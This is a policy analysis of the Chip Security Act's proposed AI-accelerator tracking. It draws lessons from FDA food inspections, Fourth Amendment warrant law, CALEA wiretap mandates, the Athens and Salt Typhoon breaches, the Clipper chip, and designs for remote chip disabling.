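The 2011 law required the FDA to increase its foreign inspections each year until they reached 19,200 in 2016, and the FDA treats that figure as still in force. It has never come close to that target, averaging 917 inspections a year from fiscal year 2018 to 2023, or about 5%. Its best year was 2019, with 1,727. It has also missed its targets for American sites every year since 2018, as GAO's *Food Safety* (2025) reports. The share of high-risk sites that the FDA failed to inspect by their deadline rose from about 7% in 2019 to 49% in 2021, during the pandemic.

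Foreign inspections cost about $38,700 each, according to GAO, so 19,200 a year would cost roughly $743 million. The FDA had 432 food investigators in July 2024, only 20 of whom worked mainly abroad. In 2023, the agency calculated that the optimal number of foreign inspections was 4,695 a year, but it didn't send the analysis to Congress or use the figure in its own planning.

The FDA's foreign food inspections have since fallen again, to 1,140 in fiscal 2025, 17% fewer than the year before (Perrone, 2026, *The agency just can’t achieve what is required*). The agency had also cut more than half of the staff who book inspectors' travel, leaving inspectors to arrange most of their own flights and hotels.

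At the FDA's average cost per inspection, 1,000 visits to foreign data centers would cost $38.7 million a year, or about 70% of what BIS spent on all enforcement in 2025. If a chip bill sets a number of inspections without funding them, that target would probably be missed, as it was under the food law. But there are far fewer data centers than food facilities, and a few hundred visits could cover most of the large ones.

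The quality of the follow-up matters as much as the number of visits. The FDA did not return within six months after 91% of the domestic inspections that found significant violations from 2017 to 2023, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the FDA's parent department. The pandemic explains some of these missed follow-ups. GAO found a similar weakness in export checks in 2004.

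The number of American food facilities with significant violations also fell, from 614 in 2004 to 56 in 2023. Food companies may have improved, or inspectors may be catching a smaller share of violations. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA find out which, and still lists that recommendation as open.

Tracing food after it leaves the site has taken even longer. The 2011 law called for better tracing records, and the FDA issued the rule in November 2022, with compliance due in January 2026. The agency then proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress barred it from enforcing the rule before July 20, 2028, according to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*. The agency's system for receiving the data should be ready that same month, officials told GAO (*Food Safety*, 2026). That would be 17 years after the law passed. The chip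 trade involves far fewer companies, but the delay is a reason to doubt that a chip tracking rule will be working a year after enactment just because the statute requires it.

### What inspectors recorded at Boar's Head

In 2024, Listeria in deli meat from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made 61 people ill and killed 10. The plant was in the stricter of the two systems. State employees inspected it under an agreement with USDA, according to the official review reproduced in Marler's *FSIS confirms that the Boar’s Head Plant it inspected for years*.

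These inspectors saw that the plant was dirty. They recorded 69 violations in the year to August 2, 2024, and an earlier note had described conditions as an "imminent threat," according to Meat+Poultry. Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cited mold on a ceiling, blood on the floor and a rancid smell in a cooler among the violations when he requested an investigation. But the plant stayed open. USDA later concluded that "inadequate sanitation practices" had contributed to the outbreak, Fortune (2025) reported.

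The recall began after Maryland's health department found Listeria in a sample of the company's products. Daily inspections had found many violations, but nobody had stopped production in response. A chip rule could avoid this by suspending deliveries automatically, for example after a second unexplained gap in a site's inventory within a year.

The Maryland test also suggests that regulators should look for evidence outside the inspected site. For chips, they could monitor what gray-market vendors in China offer for sale and trace any serial numbers they find.

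### Tired inspectors and paid auditors

Inspectors can also miss violations for reasons unrelated to the site. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied how the timing of food inspections affects their results. Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. If that decline compounds, the fifth site of the day gets about 12% fewer citations than it would have as the first. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations on visits that might make them finish late.

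Inspectors also cite more violations right after inspecting a site with poor or worsening compliance, according to the study's published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. These effects are modest, and a chip count requires less judgment than a kitchen inspection. The effects are most likely to matter for the parts that do require judgment, such as deciding whether a label looks tampered with. An inspector flying around Southeast Asia should probably see one large site a day and start with the parts that require judgment.

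A more serious problem arises when the inspected company pays the inspector. In 2008, a private auditor rated a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia "superior," months before salmonella in its products sickened more than 700 people. According to *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors* (Moss and Martin, 2009), the company paid for the audit and knew the date in advance, and the auditor, an expert in fresh produce, didn't know that peanuts were prone to salmonella.

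The best test of this arrangement concerns pollution, not food. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed the system:

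- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each change contributed.

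This matters for chips because BIS has few inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the work, but no such accreditation exists yet. The FDA already has a voluntary program in which accredited private auditors certify foreign food sites. The 2011 law requires their audits to be unannounced, and the auditors must tell the FDA immediately if they find a serious risk to public health. But the site pays the auditor, so the program has rules to limit conflicts of interest.

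The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't say who should carry out its "periodic on-site audits" or who should pay for them. The Gujarat results are a strong reason for BIS to assign the auditors itself, pay them from a fee on each exported chip, and send its own staff to repeat a random share of their checks. Auditors who expect a repeat check have less reason to accept a facility's excuses for missing chips.

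### When officials may enter without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment generally requires officials to get a warrant before searching private premises, including businesses. The Supreme Court has made an exception for "closely regulated" industries.

The exception began with *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), in which the Court said that Congress could authorize inspections of liquor dealers without a warrant. But the Court held that the agents in that case should not have broken into a locked storeroom, because the statute only allowed a fine for refusing entry. *United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the exception to licensed gun dealers. The Court reasoned that inspections have to be unannounced to work, and that anyone who takes out a federal gun license knows they will be subject to inspection.

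In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court refused to extend the exception to every workplace covered by federal safety law. If an employer turned an inspector away, the inspector would need a warrant. But such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the inspector doesn't need evidence of a violation and can instead show that the business was chosen under a neutral plan.

*New York v. Burger* (1987), about a car junkyard, set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

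The Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It struck down, 5–4, a city rule that let police examine hotel guest registers on demand. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion counted only four industries that the Court had ever treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, even though they had long needed licenses. Hotel owners were entitled to a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. (Food isn't on the list either, although lower courts have generally accepted food inspections without a warrant.)

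American data centers probably wouldn't qualify as a closely regulated industry. They have no long history of such regulation, and most of what they do, from hosting websites to storing medical records, is not inherently dangerous. The government could argue that controlled accelerators are more like guns than hotel rooms, and that an operator who accepts a license also accepts inspection. That argument is stronger against a company that holds an export license than against one that only bought chips in the United States.

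The June text avoids most of this problem by excluding chips inside the United States. If Congress later included them, the safest course would be for inspectors to get the kind of warrant described in *Barlow's*. Picking sites at random by computer could serve as the neutral plan, and a judge could approve the warrant without telling the operator, so the visit would still be a surprise. *Patel* may matter sooner, because the text lets Commerce demand records from American companies about chips they have abroad. The final rule should let a company challenge such a demand before it faces a penalty.

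None of these cases gives an American inspector a right to enter a building in Malaysia. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a foreigner's property abroad, but that only removes an American limit on the search. The inspector still needs the host government's permission, as with BIS's end-use checks. The FDA has the same problem with foreign food sites. Its main sanction is that it can put a site that refuses an inspection, or ignores notice of one, on a list of sites whose products are blocked at the border.

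### How many chips an inspector needs to check

Nobody can examine every accelerator at a site with 100,000 of them, so inspectors would check a random sample. The calculation is the same as for random return requests. If a share *p* of the chips on the inventory list is missing, each chip the inspector picks has a chance of 1 − *p* of being there, so *n* checks find at least one gap with a probability of

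**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chips missing at a site with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | about 298 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 100 |

When the missing share is small, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by that share. The size of the site hardly matters, except at small sites. A site with 200 chips, 10 of them missing, would need about 51 checks instead of 59. A fixed sample of 59 therefore detects a given missing share equally well at a site with 2,000 chips and one with 100,000, but at the larger site it could easily miss the loss of 1,000 chips. A rule should base the sample size on the number of missing chips that would matter, not on a fixed percentage of the inventory.

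The formula also assumes that the list is complete and comes from someone other than the operator. If the operator writes the list, it can leave out chips it has sold and still pass every check. The inspector should bring a list compiled from the manufacturer's and exporter's records and choose which serial numbers to check.

Even a list compiled honestly goes out of date as chips are replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, if nobody updated the list for a year, about 74% of samples of 298 chips would include at least one that seemed to be missing only because it had been replaced. When a chip is missing, inspectors should therefore request the repair record before anyone alleges smuggling.

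The other weakness is that an inspector may not recognize fakes that stand in for missing chips. If the inspector recognizes only a share *d* of the fakes, the chance of finding a gap drops to 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With 5% missing and half of the fakes passing, the inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59. If every fake passes, no sample is large enough to find the gap. Reading more stickers would not have exposed the alleged Supermicro dummies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen before attestation.

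An operator with two sites could also move chips from one to the other between visits. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day, or by asking the second site for fresh attestations while an inspector is still at the first.

### Hidden dirt and hidden chips

A food company makes its money by selling openly, and it usually wants to keep selling in the United States for years. Contamination stays in the food, so officials can test for it at the border, in a shop or after someone falls ill. A chip smuggler wants to hide the chips themselves, and once they reach China, they don't come back to an American port where officials could test them.

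A food inspector also looks for bad conditions in a working plant, such as a roof leak or a rat infestation, which are hard to remove overnight, whereas a chip inspector has to check whether any chips are missing. The data center may be clean, well run and full of equipment while the missing chips are in another country.

Food companies sometimes deceive inspectors. ProPublica reported that FDA investigators abroad had found fake test data that made products appear free of pathogens. But food inspectors usually still have a real factory to inspect. A shell company may never have had a data center, and in that case even a basic visit is valuable. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a building couldn't hold the number of chips a company bought, an inspector can tell something is wrong without a list of serial numbers.

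Inspections mainly test what a company has declared. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons program. Avellar and Grunewald use this example to argue that site visits need to be combined with other sources of information. The food comparison is therefore weak for a buyer that intends to disappear, and strongest for established cloud companies that want to buy more chips next year, because they have something to lose from a failed inspection.

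Food inspection also has a record of abuse, although most documented failures involve too little enforcement. In 1999, prosecutors charged eight federal produce inspectors at the Hunts Point wholesale market in New York with taking bribes to downgrade fruit and vegetables, which let wholesalers pay growers less. Chip inspectors would face a similar temptation with much more money involved, since a server rack can cost more than an inspector earns in a decade. This is another reason to repeat some checks with different staff.

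The system's coverage has also grown for questionable reasons. In 2008, after lobbying by American catfish farmers, Congress began moving catfish from the FDA's occasional inspections to USDA's stricter system. GAO recommended reversing the change because it would duplicate other agencies' work without necessarily making catfish safer. Critics saw it as a way to keep out Vietnamese fish. Congress acted openly, but a health inspection had become useful to domestic producers. Chip inspections could also burden foreign cloud companies more than their American competitors, especially because the June text lets Commerce vary requirements by company.

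### Periodic visits and surprise visits

The FDA inspects American food sites without warning but generally notifies foreign ones in advance. Unannounced visits more often end without an inspection. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections that the FDA counted toward its targets from 2018 to 2023 were only attempts, often because the site was closed that day or had gone out of business. The share for foreign sites was under 2%.

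That cost would be much lower for chips, because data centers run day and night. An inspector who found one shut when it was supposed to hold 20,000 working accelerators would still have learned something useful. Foreign visits still require visas and the host government's consent, so some officials there would usually know beforehand. These obstacles don't rule out unannounced visits abroad. In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would make more of them, building on a pilot program in India and China.

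The June text calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't mention notice. Rehman is right that a site could prepare for a predictable visit, but the wording doesn't prevent surprise visits. Huizenga's amendment separately lets the Secretary verify chips' ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate." Commerce could therefore require both scheduled and surprise visits in its final rule, as nuclear inspectors do. It would be safer for Congress to allow surprise visits explicitly, because a company facing its first one will have a strong incentive to argue that "periodic" means scheduled.

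Random inspections shouldn't replace those based on suspicion, however. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues reported another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra ones at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the extra inspections found few of the worst polluters. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose at its own discretion reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. BIS could use most of its visits for sites with silent chips, unusual resales or too little electricity for their declared equipment, and choose the rest at random so that no site can be sure it won't be inspected.

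If a host government insists on advance notice, BIS can still withhold the details that would most help an operator cheat. It could agree with the government on a week and a city, name the site the evening before, and wait until the inspector arrives to choose which serial numbers to check. A dishonest operator might fill some racks overnight, but it couldn't know which chips the inspector would check.

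## Building access into equipment: the telephone interception precedent

American telephone law avoids the problem of getting inspectors into a site by requiring telephone companies to build a means of interception into their own networks, ready for use when a court orders a wiretap. Congress imposed this duty in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 because digital switches and mobile phones were making lines harder to tap. Foreign spies have since broken into some of the telephone companies' networks.

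### What carriers have to build

A carrier's equipment must be able to do four things:

- isolate one customer's communications, and nobody else's, so that the government can intercept them as they happen;
- isolate "call-identifying information," which is roughly who contacted whom and when;
- deliver both in a format that the government can send on to its own premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting communications that the order doesn't cover.

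Under section 105, an interception on a carrier's premises can start only with a court order or other lawful authorization, and only if one of the carrier's employees acts to start it. The carrier therefore keeps control, and an FBI agent isn't supposed to be able to turn on a wiretap alone.

CALEA also bars officials from requiring a particular design or forbidding a carrier to offer a new service. A carrier complies if it follows a published industry standard, and anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set a better one. This approach would suit a chip rule quite well. Commerce could specify what a location check must prove and let chipmakers agree on the method in public, where outside researchers could look for flaws.

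The most important limit is that a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. If only the customer holds the key, the carrier meets its obligation by handing over the encrypted message.

Carriers had four years to comply, and Congress authorized $500 million to pay for changes to older equipment. The FCC still had to extend the main deadline to June 2000. The Chip Security Act would give Commerce one year, although a firmware update is a smaller job than refitting the country's telephone switches.

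### What officials must show, and how often they do

CALEA creates the capability, but other laws determine when officials can use it.

| What officials want | What they generally have to show |
|---|---|
| The content of calls or messages as they happen | Probable cause that someone is committing a listed crime and that the tap will pick up communications about it, and a reason why ordinary methods won't do |
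| Only the numbers and routing (a "pen register") | A certification that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Content, for foreign intelligence | Probable cause, before a special court, that the target is a foreign power or its agent |

Courts reported authorizing 1,735 criminal wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. That is about one for every 200,000 people in the country. Narcotics was the most serious offense in 51% of the applications. The 2024 total was 2,297, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), and much of the drop came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases that year. These figures understate how often the government uses carriers' systems because they leave out foreign-intelligence interception and most pen registers.

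An original wiretap order lasts up to 30 days, but judges granted 1,242 extensions, and one drug investigation in California ran for 330 days. The average wiretap cost $92,963, and that expense probably restrains officials almost as much as the paperwork does. Each location check on a chip would cost very little, so any limit on how often officials check would have to be in the rule.

In 2025, investigators encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and couldn't read the messages in 486 of them, about 93%. State wiretaps encountered encryption seven times in 2015 (The Intercept, 2016) and 229 times in 2025, even though state judges authorized far fewer wiretaps in 2025. CALEA still applies to nearly every American carrier, but anyone can put the content of their conversations beyond its reach by installing a free messaging app.

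A chip rule also can't depend on honest cooperation to the extent that CALEA does, because the operator of a data center might be the smuggler. A telephone company is rarely the suspect in a wiretap investigation and has little reason to protect the customer who is.

### From telephones to the internet

CALEA's requirements have expanded, mostly through the FCC. In 1999, the FCC required carriers to be able to report which cell tower a mobile phone was using at the start and end of a call. The Act bars officials from getting a customer's location under pen-register authority alone, but the FCC reasoned that they might have other legal authority to get it. A federal appeals court upheld the tower requirement in 2000 and rejected several other capabilities the FBI had wanted.

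The larger change came in 2005, when the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers that run their own networks and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary telephones. Congress had allowed for this by defining a carrier to include a service that the FCC finds to be a replacement for "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service," if covering it is in the public interest.

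Universities and others sued over the FCC's extension of CALEA to broadband. CALEA exempts "information services," and the FCC had already classified broadband as an information service under the Communications Act. In *American Council on Education v. FCC* (2006), the appeals court upheld the extension 2–1, deferring to the FCC's reading of an ambiguous statute and accepting that the same service could fall into different categories under different laws. The Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, so the FCC might find the same argument harder to win now.

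Attempts to go further have mostly failed. From about 2010, the FBI sought a law that would cover online messaging, but the Obama administration decided in 2015 not to ask Congress for one. In 2016, the Justice Department got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone in San Bernardino, California. The department dropped the case when the FBI found another way to unlock the phone. In 2020, three Republican senators introduced a bill to require companies to be able to decrypt data when served with a warrant. One of them was Tom Cotton, who later introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill never got a vote. The dispute over what police call "warrant-proof" encryption was still active in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025).

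In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA by stretching a loosely written part of the statute. The encryption exemption, which Congress wrote clearly, has survived for more than 30 years. The extension served the law's original purpose and went through public comment and a court challenge, so it was a fairly mild case of scope creep. But the Chip Security Act's definition of covered chips is at least as loose and subject to less court review. If Congress wants a chip rule never to cover what customers compute, it should say so in the statute.

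### The Athens affair

In March 2005, technicians looking into undelivered text messages found unauthorized software in the switches of Vodafone Greece. Someone had been using it for months to copy the calls of about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several of his ministers and an employee of the US embassy.

The switches came from the Swedish company Ericsson and contained functions for lawful interception. Vodafone hadn't bought the separate product for managing and logging wiretaps. The intruders operated the interception functions directly, so the wiretaps left no record where Vodafone would have looked (Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, *The Athens Affair*, 2007). Vodafone removed the intruders' software before the authorities could trace who was using it. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

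This is the clearest public example of spies using a lawful-access feature. The built-in functions supplied much of what the intruders needed to copy calls, and the missing records helped them stay hidden. They still had to break into the switches, and intruders that skilled might have copied calls without the functions.

The most relevant detail for chips is that the feature was present at a company that wasn't using it. An accelerator might similarly ship with a location function that matters only in certain countries. The manufacturer should leave the function out of firmware for buyers who don't need it. Where the function is present, the chip should record every use in a log the operator can read.

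### Salt Typhoon

The largest known breach of American telephone networks became public in September 2024. US officials attribute it to Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), the group breached at least nine telecommunications and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during their White House campaign.

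The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said in a November 2024 statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

The last item involves CALEA, and accounts of the law's role differ. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, states that the hack succeeded by exploiting the systems that CALEA required (EPIC, 2025). Investigators concluded that the hackers had reached systems that handle lawful intercept requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), but the hackers may have entered another way. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from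 Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the break-ins to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, not only the court-order data.

The public evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than EPIC's. Once inside the networks, the hackers reached the interception systems, which were probably among the most valuable things they found. China could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed. Nobody has shown publicly that the hackers used the interception systems to listen to calls, or that networks without those systems would have kept them out.

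The FCC first responded in January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It ruled that section 105 requires carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. A carrier would be unlikely to meet that duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. The FCC also proposed detailed cybersecurity rules for a much wider group of companies.

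In November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC withdrew both by a 2–1 vote. The majority argued that section 105 couldn't support a duty covering a carrier's entire network because the section concerns interceptions "effected within its switching premises." The majority also concluded that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, and preferred the carriers' voluntary promises to patch equipment faster, tighten access and share information. The dissenting commissioner read section 105 as creating a security duty and called the voluntary approach "governing by hope rather than by duty" (Gomez, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*).

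The majority's reading of the wording is more convincing, since the section is a single sentence mainly about how a wiretap starts. But Gomez had the better argument about incentives, because carriers had commercial reasons to fix known flaws before 2024 and many flaws remained. Drafters of a chip statute can avoid this dispute by including a security standard for the landmark servers and chip records and naming the agency that enforces it.

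In February 2026, an FBI official said that threats from Salt Typhoon were "still very much ongoing," according to CyberScoop (2026). In November, Gallagher reported that CISA had withheld a June 2022 report warning of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to pass security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right. Two former officials said the hackers did not break in through an old signaling protocol, which was one of the weaknesses the report identified.

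On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its own systems, which stores pen-register data, and found that an intrusion had exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets. The system also held personal information about the subjects of investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Press reports named China as the suspect, but Nextgov/FCW couldn't confirm this.

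A chip system would produce a similar list of suspects. When a chip missed a check, someone at Commerce would mark it for investigation, and smugglers who could read those marks would know which shipments to abandon. Commerce should keep its investigation files on a different system from the routine location results, because many more people would need access to the results.

### Misuse by people with permission

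CALEA relies on a company employee as a check on government access to customers' communications. The "exigent letters" scandal suggests that this safeguard offers limited protection.

Between 2003 and 2006, FBI staff sent three telephone companies more than 700 letters asking for call records immediately because of an emergency. Many letters promised that a subpoena was on its way. In reports published in 2007 and 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general found that often there was no emergency and nobody had asked for a subpoena. The companies had placed employees inside FBI offices, and agents came to treat them almost as colleagues. FBI staff made some requests verbally or on sticky notes. Company employees also checked records for agents who had supplied no legal paperwork, a practice staff called "sneak peeks." The FBI also improperly obtained the call records of newspaper reporters.

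The letters sought stored records, not wiretaps, so agents weren't using CALEA's interception functions. But CALEA relies on the same safeguard that failed here, a private employee who is supposed to ask for the paperwork.

Phone location data has had a similar problem. A Missouri sheriff, Cory Hutcheson, used a commercial service to locate people's phones without their consent. The service required police to upload a legal document for each search, but it gave Hutcheson locations even when he uploaded irrelevant ones, including a health insurance policy. He later went to prison.

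Chip companies might be even less inclined to refuse an improper request, because BIS decides whether they can export. A rule should therefore require a log of every official query about a chip, with the name of the person who made it and the reason, and require that the log go to an inspector general outside BIS. The exigent letters came to light because Congress had ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review how the FBI was using its powers to demand records.

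### Why the Clipper chip failed

Nvidia's preferred precedent is the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while still letting the authorities listen to them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authorization could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

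Each call carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field," a block of data that identified the chip and let investigators recover the key for that call. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the block against forgery. The checksum had just 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep generating false blocks until one passed. The chip would then encrypt the call normally, but investigators couldn't recover the key.

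Blaze showed that users could shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes the Chip Security Act, wrongly describes his discovery as a flaw that allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor. For chip tracking, the flaw is mainly a warning about evasion, because the people an official access mechanism is meant to catch may be able to defeat it easily.

Clipper failed commercially for other reasons. The government kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't fully check it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held, and Americans could get other encryption without that drawback. Clipper was voluntary, and only one commercial phone ever included it.

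Supporters of location checks can reasonably reply that nobody would hold a key to customers' files. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that Clipper exposed the content of conversations, while a location check can't read a chip's data. It also notes that Clipper needed new hardware, while a location check may need only software.

A manufacturer could still recreate part of the Clipper problem by accident if it kept a copy of every chip's secret key, because anyone who stole the copies could forge location replies for all the chips. The manufacturer needs only the matching public keys, which can check a signature but can't produce one, and a rule should forbid it to keep anything more.

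### When location becomes sensitive

While investigating a series of store robberies, the FBI obtained 127 days of one suspect's location records from his wireless carriers. The records contained 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. The FBI had a court order, but the standard for it was lower than for a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered how much such records reveal about a person and held, 5–4, that the government generally needs a warrant for records like these.

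The location points were not very precise, each placing Timothy Carpenter's phone within an area ranging from an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion relied more on the fact that people carry phones almost everywhere, so months of records can reveal their family, political, professional and religious ties. Officials could also look back at anyone's movements, because the carriers kept records on every customer.

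An accelerator in a rack doesn't travel with a person as a phone does. The best accuracy CSET expects from a location check is about 20 miles, which gives a circle of more than 1,200 square miles. A weekly check would produce 18 readings over the 127 days covered by Carpenter's records, and all 18 would show the same location if the chip hadn't moved. On these facts, a location check reveals far less about any person than Carpenter's records did.

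The answer would change if the same rule covered a graphics card in a student's laptop or a chip in a car, because the chip would move with a person and frequent checks could show where that person slept and worked. A drafter can use *Carpenter* to limit the rule. Chips at fixed industrial sites could have routine checks, but a chip that travels with an individual should be exempt, or officials should need a warrant for its location history. How often the chip is checked and how long anyone keeps the results matter more than whether a reading is accurate to five miles or 50.

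The locations of some fixed sites are also sensitive. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that a tracking system could reveal them to outsiders. For example, a friendly country's intelligence service might run accelerators in a building that it doesn't want on any list. *Carpenter* doesn't address state security concerns like this one. On-site audits or statements from a trusted company would suit such buildings better than network checks.

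*Carpenter* probably wouldn't block the Chip Security Act, which covers only chips abroad. The Court also did not decide how to treat business records that reveal location only incidentally.

### Whether every mandated mechanism is a vulnerability

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s that building in government access makes systems less safe. The extra code can contain mistakes, and attackers will concentrate on a mechanism that works the same way in millions of devices. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a paper by prominent cryptographers, added that access to encrypted messages would force engineers to give up good practices, such as deleting keys immediately after use.

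The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applied this argument to chips in 2025. Manufacturers would sell the same accelerators at home and abroad, so a flaw in the mechanism could expose the locations of chips in American military and business systems. An attacker might also use the mechanism to disrupt those chips. The Center's strongest examples concern remote disabling, which the version of the bill then before the Senate directed officials to study.

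The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location software would use authenticated channels that data centers already have. The software would run separately from customers' work, as temperature monitoring does, and couldn't slow or stop the chip. This argument is persuasive for data centers that already run Nvidia's fleet software, because their chips have keys and their operators already send information out.

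But the Fund overstates its case in two places. It says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, when the sentence it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring them. It also says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but Huizenga's June text lets Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location.

The reply can't strictly be outbound-only, as defenders of the mechanism sometimes describe it, because the chip has to receive an unpredictable challenge before it can sign anything. Engineers can limit what comes in by having the data center open the connection, so that nobody outside can start one, and by accepting only a challenge of fixed length. A message of, say, 32 random bytes leaves an attacker little room to hide an instruction. The operator can put a filter on the connection that blocks anything longer and keeps a copy of every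 exchange. The key that signs location replies should sign nothing else, because otherwise an attacker could disguise another document as a challenge and get the chip to sign it.

The update that installs the location check deserves more attention than the check itself, because whoever can sign new firmware for an accelerator can potentially change almost anything it does. Manufacturers already have that power even without a location rule, but a rule that forced operators to accept every update immediately would make it more dangerous, because operators could no longer test updates or refuse suspicious ones.

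How well the security argument fits therefore depends on the design:

| Design | What an intruder could gain | Does the argument fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply over a connection that the operator opens | One chip's rough location, or more if the new code has a serious bug | Weakly |
| A port left open for incoming checks | A way to contact the machine from outside | Fairly well |
| A central record of chips and sites | A map of American accelerators abroad | Well, but the danger is in the database |
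| Reports on what customers compute | Business secrets and personal data | Very well, as with CALEA |
| Stored copies of every chip's secret key | The ability to impersonate any chip | Very well, as with Clipper |
| A command that stops the chip | The ability to halt other people's computers | Very well, with worse consequences |

Nvidia treats these designs as the same in its slogan against backdoors, and some supporters of the Act write as if only the signed reply were possible. Because the June text leaves later mechanisms to Commerce, a company that fears the designs in the bottom half of the table has a fair reason to ask Congress to rule them out by name.

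The signed reply is also less safe for data centers that have no connection to outside networks, usually because their owners handle secrets. Adding a connection, even for a simple message, would create a new risk. On-site audits, which the Act allows, are safer for those sites, and Commerce shouldn't require network checks there just because they cost less.

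## Disabling a chip remotely: what precedent exists

The power to disable a chip remotely would be more useful to an intruder than any other kind of access that someone could build into it. Some researchers and lawmakers still want that power because a location check can reveal that a chip is missing but can't stop anyone from using it.

### Three designs and how each one fails

A stop command is a signed message that an authority sends to shut down a particular chip. The chip runs normally until the message arrives.

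Under a renewable permission, usually called a license, the chip runs until a set date or until it has used a set amount of computation. It then stops unless the issuer has sent a new signed license.

The third design, reduced performance, uses either of those triggers, but the chip slows down instead of stopping.

| Design | If the network fails | If the issuer makes a mistake | If someone steals the signing key |
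|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The chip keeps running | The chips named in the order stop | The thief can stop any chip that can receive messages |
| Renewable permission | The chip stops when its license runs out | Every chip with a missing or faulty license stops | The thief can keep smuggled chips running |
| Reduced performance | Depends on the trigger, but the chip slows instead of stopping | Small jobs slow down, and large ones may stall | The same as for the trigger |

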